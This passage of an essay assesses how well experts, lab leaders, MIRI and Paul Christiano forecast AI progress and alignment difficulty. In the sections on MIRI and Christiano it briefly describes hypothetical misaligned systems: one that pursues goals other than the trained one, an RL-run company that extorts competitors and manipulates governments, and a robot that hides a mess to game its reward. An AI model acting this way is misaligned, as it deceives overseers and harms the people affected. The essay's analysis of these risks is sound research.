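| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
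| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave these results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The two groups can also be scored by averaging (1 − p)² over the four questions, where p is the probability a group gave to what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who ruled out every result scores 1. The experts score 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25, which is better than either group.

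Such a person would have done terribly on the many questions where nothing dramatic happened, so the comparison is a little unfair. But it shows how small the experts' advantage was. The experts were also surprised, though less than the superforecasters were.

The experts may also have done better on AI only because they expected faster technological progress in general. In the same tournament, experts predicted that plants would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate than superforecasters about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

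Individual members of both groups did no better than a simple program that extended existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that the program had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

### Recent forecasts

In summer 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a regular panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached 33%, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

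Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting and sits on the panel, compared its forecasts with later events. Most panellists expected that by the end of 2026, AI systems could do tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with 80% reliability. Todd found that they could by April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $100 billion by July. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, AI experts were somewhat closer to the truth, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months.

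Company leaders had been predicting that human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who summarised the panel's early results. The average expert gave only a 23% chance that the world would look much like the panel's rapid-progress scenario by 2030. Progress since then has been closer to the company leaders' predictions, though it could still slow before the dates they gave.

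Forecasters do much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions from a survey in early 2025 with that year's actual benchmark scores. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions, the median forecast was 40% and the best system scored 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the forecast was 20 points too low. The participants had to extend a steep existing trend by only a few months, while nobody in 2017 had a comparable trend in language models to extend.

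By spring 2026, experts no longer expected faster progress than superforecasters on every question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert dated AGI to 2050 and the median superforecaster to 2047. The definition of AGI was demanding, requiring a system to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

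### Labs and researchers who bet on something else

Several labs were as ambitious as OpenAI but chose a different approach. Jeff Hawkins, who had created the PalmPilot, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to build intelligent machines by working out how the neocortex works. He argued that the core of intelligence is the brain's constant prediction of what it will sense next. Language models also learn by prediction, so he was arguably right about its importance. But Numenta wanted to copy the cortex's structure in detail, and its systems never approached what large transformers can do.

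Dileep George, another of Numenta's founders, left and started Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. Their investors included Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. Vicarious reasoned that since people learn from a few examples, a method needing millions must be missing something. In 2017 its researchers reported in Science that their brain-inspired vision model could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to keep programs out, after training on far fewer examples than rival networks needed. The result was impressive and fitted their theory. In 2022 Alphabet bought the company for its robotics business.

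Vicarious published its CAPTCHA work in the same year that Sutskever asked Musk for thousands of GPUs. A well-informed observer would have struggled to say which company had the better argument, because Vicarious had a working system that confirmed its theory, while OpenAI had a Dota bot that people could beat with unusual tactics.

Yann LeCun, who pioneered the networks used in image recognition and ran Meta's AI research for years, has a more mixed record than his reputation as a sceptic suggests. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake in which learning by prediction, without labels, was the cake and reinforcement learning was only the cherry on top. OpenAI's leaders were then moving towards games. LeCun's view was closer than theirs to the field's later approach, in which models learn mostly by prediction and reinforcement learning comes afterwards.

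He then rejected text prediction, the form of prediction that worked. In January 2022 he told Fridman that even a vastly larger GPT would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions about such situations. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds world models, which learn, largely from video, to predict how an environment will change. In 2026 he still maintains that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

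He was wrong about what text contains, but he could be right about that larger claim, and many researchers agree with him. In an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough and only 19.4% thought current methods were enough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll was small, and 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, so they can't all have meant the same thing by the term.

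### How much luck could explain

Suppose that 20 labs each choose one of five routes to AGI at random, and that only one route works. Each lab has an 80% chance of choosing wrongly, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. On average, four labs will choose correctly. Their founders will later be able to describe how they saw it coming, and some will sincerely believe it, even though they chose at random.

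Luck becomes a worse explanation as the number of correct choices grows. If every choice has five options and a lab must get k of them right, the chance that at least one of the 20 labs manages it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2^{k})^{20}$$

| Correct choices needed | Chance for one lab | Chance that at least one of 20 labs succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 99% |
| 2 | 4% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 3% |

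The calculation is too simple in three important ways. Labs don't choose independently, since people such as George move between them and the same investors fund several. Labs can also change their minds. OpenAI first chose self-play, and the calculation would count that as a failure even though its language researchers then found something better. Recognising a good result and moving the computers to it is arguably a more useful skill than guessing right in 2015. Finally, scaling was compatible with the other routes, since it helped with games as well as text, so a lab that believed in compute could be wrong about the route and still be well placed when the right one appeared.

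Reasons given in advance help distinguish foresight from luck only if they lead to predictions that someone without those reasons wouldn't make. Vicarious also had reasons for its bet, but OpenAI's scaling laws roughly predicted GPT-3's loss, which a lucky guesser could not have done.

Stated probabilities also help. If one person gives an event a 50% chance, everyone else gives it 5%, and it happens, that single forecast is substantial evidence for the first person's view, because the outcome was ten times more likely on that view than on everyone else's. Amodei recalled in 2026 that he had given scaling a 50% chance in 2019. He would earn this credit if he had written the number down at the time.

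The remaining test is whether the same people keep being right.

### What the same people predicted next

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Early in 2026 he told Patel that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. He complained that people had wrongly thought he meant companies would need 90% fewer programmers. He now called the share of lines written by AI a "very weak criterion", because programmers also design systems, test features and write memos.

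AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the same forecast as missed. The site grades what it calls the loudest predictions about AI, which are likely to be the extreme ones, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, also supports him less than he claimed. It said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, eight months after his deadline. Merged code may exclude a lot that programmers write and throw away, so this figure might be compatible with his. But his words most naturally refer to code in general, and on that reading he was too early.

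Amodei was still much closer than someone who expected AI to remain a minor aid to programmers, and his error fits Todd's rule about company leaders. He also told Patel that overall progress since 2023 had gone about as he expected, but that he might not have predicted "the specific direction of code". His forecasts tend to be better on the speed of progress than on where it will appear first.

Sutskever has moved away from the belief in scaling that made him famous. He left OpenAI in 2024 to found a smaller lab, Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to research, now with big computers. He doubted that making current systems 100 times larger would transform everything, and thought a system that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away. He soon clarified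 that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but something important would still be missing.

The rapid progress of 2026 is consistent with his view, since he had said that improvements would continue. His view is hard to refute before the 2040s, because he didn't name a task that scaled-up systems would fail to do. He also has an obvious interest in holding it, as the head of a lab with far less compute than OpenAI. Some other experts partly agree with him. An international panel wrote in the 2026 report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence that scaling is running into limits of data and compute, according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. Amodei disagrees. He told Patel that pre-training was still bringing gains and that reinforcement learning now improved with scale in the same way.

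Brockman is more confident than either of them. In April 2026 he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the debate over how far text models could go was settled, because "it is going to go to AGI". OpenAI had just given up its video generator, partly because it couldn't find enough compute for two different kinds of model. Closing a well-known product is a serious step, so he probably meant what he said. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on one approach, he answered "absolutely, yes" and said companies in the field have to make a bet.

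He also said OpenAI had started the same way, by choosing a path to AGI and focusing on it. In January 2018 he had called self-play the credible path. His new forecast is also less specific than it sounds, since he uses "text models" to mean everything built on the GPT architecture, including image generation and speech. If AGI arrives through a descendant of GPT that also learns from video and robots, he will be able to claim he was right, and LeCun may be able to as well.

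Sutskever and Brockman founded the same lab and had the same evidence in 2017, but they now disagree about whether the current approach is enough, so experience inside a leading lab evidently doesn't settle the question. Such experience does seem to go with high expectations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. People who doubt fast progress are less likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic, so the figure partly reflects who works there. Like the staff's forecast, Amodei's latest one about code has a date. He told Patel he expects AI to handle programming from start to finish within one or two years, which means by early 2028.

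## What safety researchers outside the labs assumed

In the mid-2010s, researchers who worried about advanced AI had to choose problems to work on without knowing how anyone would build it. MIRI worked on theory meant to apply to any design. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, argued in November 2016 that researchers should prepare for AGI built with existing methods. His assumption looks much better today. He joined OpenAI a few months later, but his closeness to the labs doesn't seem to explain the difference, because MIRI's researchers knew him well and had considered the same possibility. They disagreed with him mainly about whether anyone could make such a system safe.

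### MIRI's theory-first agenda

MIRI was founded under another name in 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, which later funded it, the institute spent several years mostly explaining the problem of AI safety and turned to technical research in 2013. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, December 2014) set out MIRI's first research agenda.

These researchers wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that works through every possible sequence of moves. No computer can finish that calculation, but programmers can use the description to understand what their practical shortcuts should approximate.

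One problem on the agenda concerns a program that plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each copy gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Standard causal reasoning treats the opponent's move as fixed, so defecting always seems to gain a point, and both copies defect and get 1 each. But identical programs must make the same move, so they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a decision theory that handles such cases, including harder ones where the opponent is only similar to the program or can predict it imperfectly.

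The puzzle is the same for a neural network as for a million lines of handwritten code, and MIRI valued that generality. It chose formal foundations because "little is known about the design or implementation details" of smarter-than-human systems, according to its web page for the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Soares and Fallenstein expected the theory to help whether these systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred. They skipped topics such as program verification, which many others were studying. They accepted that their work, like any done in advance, might prove irrelevant, but they thought it wiser to start early than to try to produce all the theory at the last minute.

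This reasoning has a gap, because a theory of good decisions may hold for every architecture and still be unusable if builders have no way to put it into the system. A programmer who writes an agent's reasoning by hand could follow the theory, but a lab that trains a transformer picks data and an objective, and no one chooses the model's decision theory. MIRI's agenda therefore did not assume a particular architecture, but it largely assumed that people would design an AI's reasoning rather than train it.

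Soares and Fallenstein knew that AI developers might not wait for them. They wrote that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to produce superintelligence, and that people would probably be unable to align a system built that way. They had considered something like modern AI, at least in outline, and rejected it as unsafe.

Some readers objected at the time. In a LessWrong discussion of the document, *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one commenter doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. This argument didn't depend on knowing what the labs were doing. The commenter thought safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

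### MIRI's work on machine learning in 2016

In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team would spend most of their time on machine learning for at least a year. MIRI's *May 2016 newsletter* (2016) described the subject as "advanced neural-network-inspired systems".

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, listed eight problems. One was how to train a reinforcement learner so that a person overseeing it can judge its work accurately. Another was how a system could detect that its training examples don't settle a new case. They illustrated the second problem with an old parable about an army neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the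 weather instead. A better system would have detected that its training examples included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and requested guidance.

These problems still make sense for language models, although Taylor and colleagues were not thinking mainly of language. Their examples of recent progress were image captioning, Atari games, Go and a program that learned visual concepts from a single example. They required solutions to keep working on systems far more capable than any that existed, so they rejected methods that depended on a system lacking some fact or failing to find some strategy.

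In August 2016, MIRI assigned five researchers to the machine learning agenda and at least six to the older one (MIRI 2016). About half of MIRI's researchers were therefore working from nearly the same assumption that Christiano would defend in November.

### The 2018 update

MIRI then moved away from machine learning, just as language models were starting to improve. In November 2018, five months after GPT-1, Soares published *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, written with contributions from colleagues. He said the original agenda was still a major focus, but MIRI was also pursuing new directions, including a search for an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusting each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Soares wanted a method that was just as general but produced systems people could understand. He didn't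 claim it would perform as well as deep learning, and he said it wouldn't be sorting pictures of cats any time soon.

Soares thought that AGI built on principles like those of 2018 "would still be too opaque to align in practice". His main argument was an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more offspring, but produced people whose desires only roughly match that standard, so they eat ice cream and use birth control. Similarly, a lab might use gradient descent to train a system to pursue one goal and get a capable system that pursues another.

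He did not rule out deep learning as a route to AGI. In a footnote he wrote that descendants of deep learning might be the easiest path to unalignable AGI, and perhaps to alignable AGI as well. Many of his colleagues thought AGI might come soon. But the staff disagreed about timing, and he didn't want a plan that was safe only if AGI came soon.

This holds up fairly well as a description of what might happen, but looks worse as a choice of research. To affect how labs train their models, MIRI needed to invent a new kind of optimisation, or at least a new theory of it, and get the labs to use it before they reached AGI with their existing method. Soares wrote that this was "very possible" with more help, but he didn't estimate how long it would take. The existing method improved very quickly over the next two years.

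Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private by default. One reason was that a good theory of alignment might help people build more capable AI. He reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew no outsiders would see their ideas, and noted that isolated people had often done early scientific work. MIRI's isolation thus came partly from its views about research, which makes it harder to explain those views by its isolation.

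### What Yudkowsky and Soares say now

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Yudkowsky told Lex Fridman that the model was a bit smarter than he had thought deep learning would get. He had underestimated the effect of scale, which is what Sutskever and Amodei got most clearly right.

Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that their case for danger never depended on which kind of AI arrived. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they apply it to systems that labs grow through training without understanding the result. Yudkowsky had made a narrower version of this defense in October 2023, when the writer Matthew Barnett argued online that GPT-4's good grasp of human values counted against MIRI's older arguments. He replied that MIRI had always been talking about getting human values into an AI's preferences, not just into its knowledge of the world.

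The 2014 agenda supports him on this point. Three and a half years before GPT-1, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a system has to pursue its makers' intentions, not just be smart enough to work them out. They compared a system that only understands those intentions to people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and keep using contraceptives.

But they also worried about how a system would learn what people value. If programmers labeled scenes of happy people as good, the simplest rule that fit the examples might be that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and the system might build smiling puppets. They thought it would be hard to collect examples that covered everything people care about. Training on text has made this problem easier. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that it was unclear how anyone would teach a system human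 values when reinforcement learning in simulated environments dominated, but that language models now absorb much of this from what people write. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left AI safety work in December 2025, told the publication that a pre-trained model "understands human values fairly innately now".

MIRI's argument has therefore lost one of its supports. The remaining question is whether a model that understands human values will act on them when it is much more capable than its overseers. That question doesn't depend on whether the model is a transformer, and Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly claim to have asked it early. Their research did less well than their argument. Both came to feel that their own alignment research had failed and that they had no new direction promising enough to pursue.

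### Christiano's "Prosaic AI alignment"

Christiano published "Prosaic AI alignment" on his blog on 19 November 2016. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean a system that can replicate human behaviour but is built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He imagined a large neural network with simple additions such as memory and attention, trained by some form of reinforcement learning.

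He first considered what would happen if somebody built one. A reinforcement learner pursues whatever reward its makers can calculate, and nobody knew how to turn human wishes into such a reward. His example was an automated company that uses reinforcement learning to maximise profit. It might make cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also be better at extorting them and manipulating governments. Law enforcement can restrain such companies and shareholders can keep the proceeds while the companies are weak, but both may lose control as the companies become stronger.

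People could agree to run only handicapped systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few violators might overtake everyone else. Christiano thought the world would probably cope, though with an unacceptable risk of disaster. He also didn't expect safety methods to appear automatically as AI improved. In 2016 a programmer could already write code that might produce superhuman reinforcement learning given enough computing power, but nobody knew what code to write for the known ideas about alignment, or even which experiments to run.

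Christiano then answered the objection that it was too early to start. By definition, building prosaic AGI would reveal no deep new principle, so researchers who waited would learn mostly details. He also put a limit on how much not knowing those details could reduce the expected value of safety work. Suppose that labs might use any of several designs, that each would need completely different safety work, and that the most likely design has a 40% chance of being used. Work on that design has a 40% chance of being useful. Knowing the design in advance would raise this to 100%, so not knowing it reduces the expected value by a factor of 2.5, which is 1 divided by the probability. This is only an average, and in the other 60% of cases the work would be wasted. But Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were a few large choices of architecture, so the factor would be small.

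He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, and his case did not require it to be likely. He said that one lesson of the previous 30 years was that learning algorithms with a lot of data and computation do surprisingly well compared with methods that require understanding how to think. Even if AGI needed a new idea, he expected it to share many techniques with existing systems. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times more if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later, when many more people will have worked on the problem. An early arrival also makes it more likely that no new idea was needed.

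That last guess has a large effect. The table uses a simpler assumption than Christiano's, that prosaic AGI would arrive within 15 years and any other kind later. If p is the chance of prosaic AGI, the prosaic case accounts for 10p / (10p + 1 − p) of the total value of alignment work.

| Chance of prosaic AGI | Share of the value of alignment work |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 53% |
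| 20% | 71% |
| 40% | 87% |

A researcher who accepted these assumptions and thought prosaic AGI was only 10% likely should still have given it about half of the effort. This fits Christiano's conclusion that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

The calculation also holds only if work on prosaic AGI is as likely to succeed as work on anything else, which MIRI denied. If it is a tenth as likely to succeed, the factor of ten cancels, and a 10% chance of prosaic AGI again deserves 10% of the effort. Christiano replied that nobody had a rigorous argument that the problem was impossible, and that it is very hard to show that a problem of this kind has no solution. If it was impossible, he wanted strong evidence of that soon, because the world would then have to rely on agreements to slow down.

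### What Christiano got right

The essay came seven months before the first known email in which Sutskever put compute at the top of OpenAI's priorities. In July 2017, Sutskever still thought several key ideas were missing, while Christiano had already taken seriously the possibility that none were. Amodei's essay on compute, which makes much stronger claims for scale, dates from 2017 or 2018.

However, Christiano was making an easier claim than theirs. He said only that AGI without new ideas was plausible enough to prepare for, not that it would happen or that anyone should spend millions of dollars on computers to find out. He gave it a probability of "more than 10%", so he gets only modest credit now that it looks increasingly likely. Like OpenAI's leaders, he expected reinforcement learning to be the main training method, and he wrote nothing about predicting text. His worry about reinforcement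 learning has become more relevant again since labs began using it to train reasoning models, but he didn't foresee the pre-training that comes before it.

Christiano looked back on his record ten years later in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November. By then he had led alignment work at OpenAI, founded and headed the Alignment Research Center, run AI safety for the US government's AI Safety Institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi (2026) quotes him as generally very happy with many of the things he had written. Christiano said the most obvious way he had been wrong was that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the labs didn't slow down.

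In 2016 Christiano wrote that if prosaic AGI was possible, there was a significant chance of roughly human-level AGI in the next 10 to 20 years. The early end of that range fell in the same month as the interview, so the essay was less wrong about timing than his remark suggests, though presumably he thought the later years much more likely. Zvi commented that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano described in 2026 was remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Zvi is judging from general familiarity with Christiano's views, but the essay supports the comparison on at least one point, since in both years Christiano feared systems that learn to pursue whatever their training rewards and expected competition to make people deploy them anyway.

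### Who counts as an outsider

Christiano wasn't working for a lab when he wrote the essay in November 2016. In the introduction to an interview with him, Filan (2021) says that he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then went to OpenAI.

Christiano's contacts make this a weak example of what an outsider could see alone. In June 2016 he and five other researchers had published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, and Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley. They used a cleaning robot to illustrate five practical problems. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up because its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might need more supervision than people have time to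 give, do something dangerous while experimenting, or fail in a building unlike the ones it trained in.

Two of the six soon joined OpenAI, Amodei within weeks and Christiano early in 2017. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years (*OpenAI general support*, 2017), and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano both advised it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Christiano was therefore well placed to hear what Amodei believed about scale in those months.

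Christiano probably wasn't relying on secret results, though. OpenAI's Dota 2 bot and its sentiment neuron work didn't produce their important evidence until 2017, and Amodei's measurements at Baidu had been public since December 2015. Every reason he gives in the essay was available to anyone who followed machine learning. Conversation might have made him take those reasons more seriously, but no document could show whether it did.

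MIRI's researchers also had ties to the labs. Christiano had written a technical report for MIRI in 2014 and a paper on cooperation between programs with Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and others. Taylor and colleagues credited conversations with him for some of the topics in their 2016 agenda, and noted that it overlapped a fair amount with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". In April 2017 Soares gave a talk at Google that the Future of Life Institute later published. MIRI had fewer ties to the labs than Christiano did, but it could easily have learned what he thought and why.

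### Why they disagreed

Distance from the labs therefore doesn't explain the difference well. In 2016 Christiano and MIRI's staff all worked outside the labs, in the same city, and read each other's work. MIRI's leaders kept following Christiano's research after he went to OpenAI. In his 2018 update, Soares called him a "top-tier researcher" who was attempting a direct solution to the core problems, but Soares still chose different work.

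Taste in research explains more. Soares wrote that many people at MIRI had backgrounds in physics, or interests in formal logic and the theory of programming languages. Besides wanting humanity to survive, he wrote, most of them probably shared a taste for getting the foundations right. MIRI had previously hired only people whose taste was extremely close to its own. A group selected this way will tend to conclude that the important problems are theoretical, however much its members know about neural networks.

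Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research, according to the funder's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). In October 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, still only an eighth of its grant to OpenAI. MIRI continued with its approach despite these doubts from a funder with close ties to OpenAI.

But Christiano had a taste for theory too. He was writing a thesis in learning theory when he published the essay, and he later left OpenAI to do theoretical work. He explained in a 2021 *AMA*, an online question session, that he mostly wanted to work on more conceptual questions and that OpenAI wasn't the best place for them. Yet he didn't set existing methods aside, so a taste for theory isn't enough by itself to make someone do so.

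The most flattering explanation for MIRI's choice of research is that it was hedging. The future was uncertain, other people were starting to study machine learning systems, and somebody ought to prepare for the other possibilities. Soares and Fallenstein gave a version of this argument in 2014 when they restricted themselves to neglected topics, and MIRI's even split in 2016 fits it well. The explanation fits less well by 2018, because someone who is only hedging expects the other approaches to have a decent chance of working. Soares did say that MIRI should do what it was best at, but he also argued that work on making current systems more robust would leave AGI too opaque to align, even if that work made major progress.

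The remaining disagreement was about whether systems trained by gradient descent could be aligned. MIRI thought that probably nobody would be able to align them, so it saw even a high chance that labs would build AGI that way as a reason to look for another method. Christiano thought nobody had grounds for such confidence. Neither position depended on a forecast of what the labs would do, so better information about their plans would hardly have changed either side's view.

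Christiano has proved right about much of how labs would build advanced AI, but it is still unclear whether anyone can align it. He is now less reassuring about alignment than his dispute with MIRI might suggest. He told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to work out a solution while they are rapidly improving.

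## What outsiders could have inferred from public evidence, and when

Christiano and MIRI disagreed for reasons that had little to do with secret information, so an outsider might also have reached the labs' other views from published work. A few people wrote arguments with known dates about computing power and AI, the earliest of which came decades before OpenAI existed. They predicted scale well, but they did much less well at predicting the architecture and the route to AI.

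### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know how much computing power would match a human brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, because robot vision programs did a similar job. He estimated that the retina detects a million edges and movements about ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain would need

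$$10^{6} \times 10 \times 100 \times 10^{5} = 10^{14}\ \text{instructions per second.}$$

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing speed against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue ran at about a thirtieth of the estimated speed, and Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This check is weak because nobody had measured that share.

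He extrapolated the fall in computer prices and predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach 100 trillion instructions a second in the 2020s. A graphics card that cost about $700 in 2020 could do roughly that many low-precision operations a second on a neural network, so the forecast looks very good if such operations count as instructions.

Moravec also expected programs to learn more of their content as computers became more powerful. He noted that programs for reading printed text had relied on hand-built detectors when computers were slow, and had switched to learning from examples when computers became faster. He thought large computers at a factory would do the training and manufacturers would copy the results into cheaper machines. Labs now do something similar, though most of the copies run in data centres.

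Moravec's figure is for running a mind, and training one takes much more computation. A machine of that speed would have needed about 100 years to train GPT-3. The factory computer he suggested, 1,000 times as fast, would have needed about five weeks.

Moravec was wrong about who would pay for AI research. Supercomputers in 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of the computing power he thought was needed to match a human brain, but he thought their owners would never use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so AI research would have to "wait for the power to become more affordable". This fits AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the image recognition contest in 2012 after training on two $500 graphics cards. Someone who had read Moravec would have expected AI to improve as computers became cheaper, but not that a company would spend millions of dollars on a single training run,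 as happened with GPT-3.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he set out how his forecasts had changed since the 1970s.

| Date of forecast | Operations per second needed | When computers would reach this |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about 10 years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | Not restated | In about 20 years, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories made |
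| Mid-1980s, for his 1988 book *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | By about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | In the 2020s, for $1,000 |

Each of Moravec's estimates of the brain's power was ten times the last. His two early dates depended on spending that never happened, so they aren't simply wrong, but people who call him a prophet usually quote the later ones. His method was still far better than the common view among AI researchers in the 1970s. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

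Bostrom (1998) compared the brain with future hardware, as Moravec had, and argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century.

### Cannell on general learning

In mid-2015, before OpenAI existed, Jacob Cannell made a case much closer to the one Amodei later made inside the company. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015), Cannell, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, compared the theory that evolution built many brain modules, each specialised for a particular task, with the theory that it built a general learning system and people acquire nearly all their mental abilities by learning.

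Cannell thought that experiments favoured general learning. In one, researchers rerouted the visual nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound, and that part learned to process images. Some blind people learn to find their way by listening to echoes, using visual areas of the brain. He also cited deep learning, which had recently succeeded in vision, speech and Atari games using simple learning methods on fast chips.

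If the brain's design is simple and its abilities come from data, AGI needs a general learning method, enough data and roughly a brain's worth of computation. Cannell estimated that one GPU could handle a network with 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections, and that the brain has 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. By either measure, matching the brain would take 10,000 GPUs. He didn't calculate this figure himself, but he wrote that the goal could soon be within reach of a large organization. Microsoft's supercomputer for OpenAI had 10,000 GPUs five years later. The match is partly a coincidence, because those chips were much faster than the ones he had in mind and GPT-3 had only 175 billion parameters.

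Cannell also wrote that the most natural way to control what a learning system becomes is to control its training, a conclusion about safety that resembles Amodei's comparison with snowflakes.

He expected the design to resemble the brain and the training to take place in virtual worlds, and he didn't mention learning from large amounts of text. He was speculating about anatomy when he described a controller that could open or close the connection between every pair of brain modules, and he admitted that he didn't know whether the brain worked that way. A transformer similarly calculates a weight for every pair of positions in a text, but nobody could have built one from his description.

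A commenter replied that people always claim the brain works like whatever AI technique is currently popular, and noted that deep learning needed millions of examples, usually labelled, where a person needs few. The point about examples was a good objection in 2015, and it still counts against the comparison with the brain. It turned out to matter less for building capable systems, because labs found a supply of examples that needed no labels.

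Cannell based his argument on published research in neuroscience and machine learning. He made it two years before Sutskever's email of July 2017 and more than a year before Christiano's essay on prosaic AGI.

### "AI and Compute"

By 2018 outsiders had better evidence than comparisons with animals. Baidu had published its power laws in December 2017. In May 2018 Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez reported in OpenAI's *AI and compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

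They estimated the compute for each system in one of two ways. When they knew the network's design, they counted the operations needed to process one example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the chips' top speed, the training time and the fraction of that speed they thought the chips had achieved, usually a third. AlexNet took five or six days on two GPUs with a top speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second each, so its total was

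$$2 \times 0.00158 \times 5.5 \times 0.33 \approx 0.006\ \text{PF-days.}$$

Counting operations directly gave 0.0054, which is close. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is easily enough to measure 300,000-fold growth.

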